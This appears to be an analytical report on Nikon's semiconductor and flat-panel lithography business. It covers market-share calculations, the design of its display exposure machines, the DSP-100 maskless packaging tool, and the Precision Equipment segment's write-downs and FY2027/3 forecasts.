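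Resolution specifications can be similarly misleading. Canon specifies 90 nm for its 2012 KrF scanner, and Nikon specifies 110 nm for the S220D. Canon's lens has a larger numerical aperture (0.86 against 0.82), but by the Rayleigh formula this would only reduce 110 nm to about 105 nm. The rest of the difference comes from a lower k1 (0.31 against 0.36), which may partly reflect more demanding assumptions about the resist and illumination.

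The cost of matching machines from different makers also puts Canon and Nikon at a disadvantage here. ASML's KrF scanners share parts of their platform, including the wafer stage, with its immersion scanners, so a factory that already uses ASML machines has less checking to do when it adds a KrF scanner. Nikon is using the same strategy with the S333F, but it works best in factories that already have Nikon immersion scanners, and Nikon has sold few of those lately.

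Speed also matters more to some buyers than others. A memory maker can keep a machine that processes 400 wafers an hour busy all day, but a company that makes small batches of many different power chips may care more about price, service and the ability to use its old masks. This is one reason Nikon can still sell i-line steppers against much larger rivals.

### Market share by units

In its results for FY2026/3, Nikon gives a market of 570 chip lithography machines and its own sales as 22 new and five refurbished. A year earlier the market was 625, and Nikon sold 18 new and 10 refurbished. The simplest calculation uses only the new machines:

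FY2026/3: 22 / 570 = 3.9%

FY2025/3: 18 / 625 = 2.9%

Nikon does not define its market total. If the total includes refurbished machines, Nikon's own refurbished machines should count too, which gives shares of 4.7% and 4.5%. If it includes EUV scanners, and these made up, say, 50 of the 570 units, Nikon's new machines would make up 4.2% of the rest. Neither assumption alone takes Nikon's share above 5%.

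The apparent rise from 2.9% to 3.9% is less secure, because the market figures are for calendar years. Nikon sold 15 of its 27 machines for FY2026/3 between January and March 2026, after the market year had ended. Nikon also publishes quarterly totals, which make it possible to line up the periods:

2024: 20 + 4 + 6 + 2 = 32 machines, or 5.1% of 625

2025: 16 + 2 + 7 + 3 = 28 machines, or 4.9% of 570

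These totals include refurbished machines, so they may overstate Nikon's share, but they show no increase. Nikon sold between 19 and 26 new machines in calendar 2025, a share of 3.3% to 4.6%. From October 2024 to March 2025, it sold 14 new machines and four refurbished ones. Sixteen of those 18 sales came after December, so at least 12 of the 16 were new. From April to December 2025, it sold 12 machines, of which at most five were refurbished. For 2024, the same method gives 12 to 26 new machines, too wide a range to establish whether the share rose or fell.

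Nikon forecasts a market of 580 machines in calendar 2026. Canon's forecast of 221 machines for itself would be 38% of that, and Nikon's 23 new machines would be about 4%. Nearly all of the remaining 336 machines, or 58%, would be ASML's. This estimate assumes that Nikon and Canon count machines in the same way, and it relies on forecasts that may be wrong. Canon had already lowered its forecast from 227.

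### Shares by light source and by value

Canon expected to sell 155 i-line and 66 KrF machines in 2026, according to 日本時事新聞. Comparing these figures with Nikon's actual sales in FY2026/3 and its forecast for FY2027/3 gives Nikon 10–11% of the two companies' combined i-line sales and 3–6% of their combined KrF sales. Nikon's share of the whole market must be lower for both types, because ASML also sells them.

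Nikon sold three dry ArF machines in FY2026/3, which would be 10% of a market of 30 machines or 6% of a market of 50. It sold no immersion machines that year, leaving that market to ASML. I-line is Nikon's largest category by volume, but Canon outsells it there by about eight to one.

Nikon's share by value is smaller than its share by units. Comparing the revenue of whole businesses at ASML, Canon and Nikon gives a rough ceiling of 2.9% for Nikon. ASML's sales were €7.5 billion in July to September 2025, or about €30 billion at an annual rate (EconoTimes, *ASML Reports €11.66 Billion in Q3 Net Sales*, 2026). Canon's industrial business had revenue of about 360 billion yen in 2025 (FACTA, *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン／秘策は先端半導体装置「NIL」／開発に足掛け10年*, 2026), and Nikon's Precision Equipment Business had 167 billion yen in FY2026/3. At Nikon's average exchange rate of 175 yen to the euro, that is about €2.1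 billion for Canon and just under €1 billion for Nikon.

Nikon's share of chip lithography alone must be well below that, because the Nikon figure includes 32 display machines, more than the chip machines it sold. If chip machines and their servicing made up half the segment's revenue, the share would be about 1.5%. ASML's lead has probably grown since, as its sales for the same quarter of 2026 were 55% higher. FACTA describes Nikon as the one lithography maker that isn't benefiting from the AI boom.

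The gap comes mainly from the mix of machines. ASML's sales include EUV and immersion scanners, the most expensive types, while most of Nikon's machines are i-line. The effect is strong even between neighbouring types. For example, Canon sold 42 chip machines in July to September 2026, fewer than a year earlier, but earned more from them because it sold more KrF scanners, which cost more than i-line machines.

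Some invented prices illustrate how much this matters for Nikon. Suppose an i-line machine costs 1 unit, a KrF scanner 2, a dry ArF scanner 4 and an immersion scanner 12, whether new or refurbished. The value of Nikon's sales would then have fallen 79%, from 195 units in FY2024/3 to 40 in FY2026/3, while the number of machines fell by only 41%. The forecast sales for FY2027/3 would be worth 85, more than double the year before, with just two more machines sold. Nikon's share of new machines sold would barely change, from 3.9% to 4.0%.

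## Flat-panel display machines and the results of the Precision Equipment segment

Display machines are Nikon's strongest lithography business. Nikon sold 32 of them in FY2026/3, compared with 27 chip machines, and it makes about half of those sold worldwide. Even so, the Precision Equipment Business was not profitable that year.

### Exposing a plate with many lenses

A flat-panel display has tiny transistors at every pixel. Panel makers build them in patterned layers on glass, much as chipmakers do on silicon. They sort the glass plates into generations by size. A Gen 6 plate measures 1.5 by 1.85 m, a Gen 8.5 plate 2.2 by 2.5 m, and a Gen 10.5 plate 2.94 by 3.37 m, which is 140 times the area of a 300 mm wafer. The best size depends on the product. A Gen 10.5 plate holds eight 65-inch television panels, while a Gen 8.5 plate, with more than half the area, holds only three.

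A single lens wide enough for such plates would be very heavy and hard to make, so Nikon uses an array of smaller ones. Each lens prints a strip as the mask and plate move past it. The lenses are in two staggered rows, so the strips from the second row fill the gaps left by the first.

The joins between strips are the difficult part, because viewers can easily see a sharp line across a large screen. Each lens therefore lights a trapezoidal patch whose slanted ends overlap the neighbouring patches. A point in the overlap receives a fraction t of the full exposure from one lens and the remaining 1 − t from the next. If the second lens is out of position by a small distance d, the printed pattern shifts by roughly (1 − t) · d, so the error grows gradually across the overlap instead of appearing all at once.

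The array also helps with distorted glass, because Nikon can adjust each lens separately to follow an uneven stretch. A stretch of one part in a million moves the far end of a Gen 6 plate by 1.85 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre). Canon's display machines use large curved mirrors instead, which print a wide field without joins. Nikon has to keep many lenses matched to one another, but it can cover a wider plate by adding lenses.

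### The models and their buyers

The first digits of Nikon's model numbers indicate the plate size. The FX-88SL is for Gen 8 plates, the FX-103 series for Gen 10.5 and the FX-6ASLH for Gen 6. Nikon began taking orders for the FX-6ASLH, the newest of these, in October 2026. It prints lines 0.85 µm wide, about 22 times as wide as those from an immersion scanner.

Lines that coarse don't need a large aperture. If the FX-6ASLH uses 365 nm light and has the same k1 as Nikon's i-line stepper, 0.48, the Rayleigh formula gives an NA of about 0.21, compared with the stepper's 0.62. The range of heights over which an image stays sharp is roughly proportional to λ / NA², so it would be about nine times as large as the stepper's. The larger range helps because a thin glass plate more than a metre wide is hard to hold flat.

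Finer lines let panel makers fit more pixels into an inch. At 500 pixels per inch, typical of a good phone, the pixels are 51 µm apart. If each pixel has three colours side by side, each colour gets a space 17 µm wide for several transistors and their wiring. At 1,500 pixels per inch, which would suit a headset, that space shrinks to under 6 µm, enough for only three 0.85 µm lines with gaps of the same width.

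Nikon doesn't name the buyers in its results, but few companies make panels on this scale. The most likely customers are BOE, TCL CSOT, Tianma and Visionox in China and Samsung Display and LG Display in South Korea. Samsung Display and BOE have been building factories to make OLED panels for laptops and tablets on plates slightly larger than Gen 8.5. Those projects probably explain some of the jump in Nikon's Gen 7 and 8 sales in FY2025/3.

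### Units and market share

Nikon (2026) gave these unit sales in its May results presentation:

| Financial year | Gen 5 and 6 | Gen 7 and 8 | Gen 10.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023/3 | 17 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| FY2024/3 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| FY2025/3 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| FY2026/3 | 17 | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| FY2027/3 (forecast) | 10 | 16 | 1 | 27 |

The total more than doubled in FY2025/3, even though Nikon sold none of its largest machines. Panel makers buy machines in waves as they equip new factories, and they had stopped buying machines for giant television plates before they began buying them for mid-sized plates.

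The FX-6ASLH seems to be arriving at a poor time, because Nikon expected Gen 5 and 6 sales to fall from 17 to 10. The new model will probably add little to sales before March 2027, because Nikon opened orders only halfway through the year and counts a sale only after installation.

Nikon puts the whole market at 58 machines in calendar 2024 and 67 in 2025. Dividing its own financial-year sales by those figures gives a steep drop in share:

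FY2025/3: 38 / 58 = 66%

FY2026/3: 32 / 67 = 48%

Most of that drop comes from the mismatch between financial and calendar years, since Nikon sold 12 display machines between January and March 2025. By calendar year, its quarterly totals give:

2024: 5 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 31 machines, or 53% of 58

2025: 12 + 7 + 8 + 7 = 34 machines, or 51% of 67

Nikon's share therefore hardly changed. Nikon forecast a market of 50 machines for calendar 2026. Its 27 machines for FY2027/3 would be 54% of that, but this comparison has the same weakness. If the market does shrink by a quarter, Nikon could hold its share and still sell fewer machines.

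Canon, the only other large supplier, probably accounted for most of the remaining machines, which numbered 27 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The two companies are thus close to equal in displays, where Nikon doesn't compete with ASML.

### Digital machines for chip packaging

Nikon has adapted its display technology for advanced packaging, in which manufacturers join several chips, such as an AI processor and its memory, on a base with fine wiring. The DSP-100 packaging machine uses the same kind of lens array as Nikon's display machines. It needs no mask because a spatial light modulator, a grid of tiny switchable elements, forms the pattern directly from the design data.

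The machine prints 1 µm lines on square panels up to 600 mm wide. Square panels waste less space than round wafers when the packages are large. A 300 mm wafer holds four packages of 100 by 100 mm, while a 600 mm panel holds 36, or nine times as many on about five times the area.

Working without a mask saves the cost of making one and allows quick changes to a design. The machine can also adjust the pattern for each panel, which helps when chips have shifted slightly while being fixed in place. The drawback is the amount of data the machine must handle. Nikon rates the DSP-100 at 50 panels of 510 by 515 mm an hour, or one every 72 seconds. If the pattern consists of dots half as wide as the finest line, each panel needs about a trillion dots, or 15 billion a second.

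Nikon plans a second model in this range, the DSP-110, and intends to reach a resolution of 0.5 µm. Halving the width of the dots would quadruple their number, so the machine would need sharper optics and would have to either process data four times as fast or run at a lower output.

Nikon was taking orders for the DSP-100 by November 2025, according to its *2026年3月期 第2四半期決算報告* (2025), and had secured its first by May 2026. One order is weak evidence of demand. According to FACTA, Nikon trails Canon in advanced packaging and will also have to compete with ORC Manufacturing, a small but highly successful Japanese specialist in maskless exposure.

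### Two years of write-downs

The figures below, for the whole Precision Equipment Business, are in billions of yen.

| | FY2025/3 | FY2026/3 | FY2027/3 (forecast of May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 201.9 | 167.2 | 188.0 |
| Operating profit | 1.5 | −4.5 | 12.0 |
| One-time items | −14.1 | −9.2 | – |
| Profit without one-time items | 15.6 | 4.7 | 12.0 |

The segment's revenue fell 17% in FY2026/3, and its small profit became a loss. The best-known cause is an impairment of 5.7 billion yen, meaning that Nikon reduced the stated value of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by an amount it no longer expects to earn back. Without the impairment, the segment would have made a profit of 1.2 billion yen.

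That correction is incomplete, because Nikon also wrote down inventory by 5.5 billion yen and spent 0.8 billion yen reorganizing its service bases. It also gained 2.9 billion yen from transferring a business, which it identified as wafer-bonding research and development. Removing all these items gives the profit of 4.7 billion yen in the table.

Reported profit fell by 6.0 billion yen year on year, but profit excluding one-time items fell by 10.9 billion yen, or 70%. The reported decline was smaller because FY2025/3 had even larger one-time charges, including a 7.8 billion yen impairment and a 5.0 billion yen inventory write-down.

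The label "one-time" is questionable for costs that Nikon recorded in two successive years. Over the two years combined, the segment had an adjusted profit of 20.3 billion yen and a reported loss of 3.0 billion yen. Write-downs also raise later reported profits, because they reduce future depreciation and the recorded cost of any written-down stock that Nikon sells.

Nikon may have to write down more inventory if customers postpone immersion scanners again. At the end of March 2026 the segment still held 127.4 billion yen of inventory, up from 116.7 billion a year earlier and equal to about nine months of revenue. Some of this is normal, because Nikon builds large machines slowly and keeps spare parts for old ones.

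### Display machines, chip machines and servicing

Nikon gives no separate figures for each activity, but it attributes the fall in revenue in FY2026/3 to selling fewer display, dry ArF and immersion machines, and the fall in profit to the dry ArF and immersion machines alone. Display machines became more profitable even though Nikon sold six fewer, and service revenue was higher than planned.

The quarterly figures for FY2026/3 give a little more detail. Revenue and profit are again in billions of yen, and profit excludes one-time items.

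| Quarter | Display machines | i-line machines | KrF and dry ArF machines | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 33.8 | 1.8 |
| July–September 2025 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 36.0 | −0.9 |
| October–December 2025 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 34.8 | −2.4 |
| January–March 2026 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 62.6 | 6.2 |

In the first nine months of the year, Nikon sold almost no chip machines except i-line ones, so display machines and servicing must have brought in most of the Precision Equipment segment's 104.6 billion yen of revenue. The segment lost 1.5 billion yen over that period. All of the year's adjusted profit came in the last quarter, when Nikon sold six of the year's seven KrF and dry ArF scanners.

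This pattern fits a business with high fixed costs, in which sales of a few expensive machines determine whether a quarter is profitable. But Nikon also sold more display machines in the last quarter, so the pattern doesn't prove this. The figures are also too irregular to work out prices. Between the first two quarters Nikon sold six more machines, but revenue rose by only 2.2 billion yen and profit fell. Differences between models and changes in service revenue could both have contributed.

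### The forecast for FY2027/3

In May 2026 Nikon forecast that operating profit would improve by 16.5 billion yen, to 12.0 billion. Of that improvement, 9.2 billion would come from not repeating the one-time costs. The other 7.3 billion depended mainly on selling seven more dry ArF and immersion scanners than the year before.

Nikon also expected revenue to rise by 20.8 billion yen while display, i-line and KrF sales fell. If nothing else changed, the seven extra ArF machines would have to bring in an average of at least 3 billion yen each, plus enough to replace the lost sales of other types. A weaker yen and growth in servicing could make the target easier to reach.

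Nikon expected nearly all the revenue growth to come in the first half, with revenue rising to 89.0 billion yen from 69.8 billion a year earlier. But it forecast only 2.5 billion yen of profit for that half and 9.5 billion for the second. A delay of a few weeks in installing scanners in early 2027 could therefore remove much of the year's profit.

On 30 October, Nikon replaced its August forecast of a company-wide operating loss of 5.5 billion yen for the first half with a profit of 9.0 billion yen. It attributed the change to higher service revenue in Precision Equipment "amid favorable semiconductor market conditions", refunds of US tariffs, and lower spending, but didn't say how much each contributed. The refunds may not recur, and some of the spending was postponed rather than cut.

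Nikon raised its full-year profit forecast by much less, from 11.0 billion to 16.5 billion yen, so the implied profit for the second half fell from 16.5 billion to 7.5 billion yen. It lowered its revenue forecast mainly because of weaker camera sales. It raised its profit outlook for the Precision Equipment, Healthcare and Industry businesses based on their first-half results.

Nikon's results of 5 November confirmed the improvement. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon's second quarter financial results* (2026) reports first-half revenue of 334.5 billion yen, up 7%, and an operating profit of 9.9 billion yen for July to September. Quartr's *Nikon (7731) Q1 2027 earnings summary* gives a loss of 1.0 billion yen for the previous quarter, so the first-half operating profit was about 8.9 billion yen. Net profit was 10.7 billion yen, double that of a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Nikon Corporation H1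 Profit Rises* (2026).

Pageau (2026) reported in *Nikon imaging sales fall 11% as company returns to profitability* that camera sales fell 11%, so the growth came from Nikon's other businesses. The decline implies camera revenue of about 129 billion yen, which leaves about 205 billion for everything else, up from 168 billion a year earlier. In May, Nikon had planned 200 billion for these other businesses, including the 89.0 billion for Precision Equipment. The segment probably came close to its target or passed it, although stronger sales of healthcare or industrial products could have made up for a modest shortfall.

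### Criticism and the investment plan

FACTA faulted Nikon in August 2026 for missing the AI boom and said the company had little choice but to look for products that ASML doesn't make. It also described harsh criticism from shareholders at the annual meeting in June, after the largest net loss in Nikon's history.

The criticism of the lithography business is mostly fair, but most of Nikon's record operating loss of 112.4 billion yen in FY2026/3 came from a 90.6 billion yen impairment in its metal 3D printing business. Precision Equipment accounted for 4.5 billion yen of the loss.

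Nikon also receives some income from the AI boom, though little of it comes from new scanners. Busy chip factories need more servicing, as the October revision showed. Nikon sells EUV components, among other products, through its Industry Business. It expected the whole business to earn 12.0 billion yen in FY2027/3, as much as Precision Equipment, on less than half the revenue.

Ohmura, who came from the company's chip equipment business and became president shortly before the June meeting, wants to spend a large part of the 360 billion yen growth budget on chip lithography. FACTA describes digital lithography as one of the main parts of his recovery plan.

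His strategy partly accepts FACTA's argument. In packaging, Nikon can use its display optics in a growing market where it doesn't have to match its machines to ASML's scanners. Immersion is a riskier investment because that matching is required and Nikon's next platform is still years away.

For the first year, FY2027/3, Nikon forecast research and development spending of 20.5 billion yen for Precision Equipment, slightly less than the 21.6 billion of the year before. It planned to raise capital expenditure across the company from 59.8 billion to 75.0 billion yen but didn't say how much of the increase would go to lithography.
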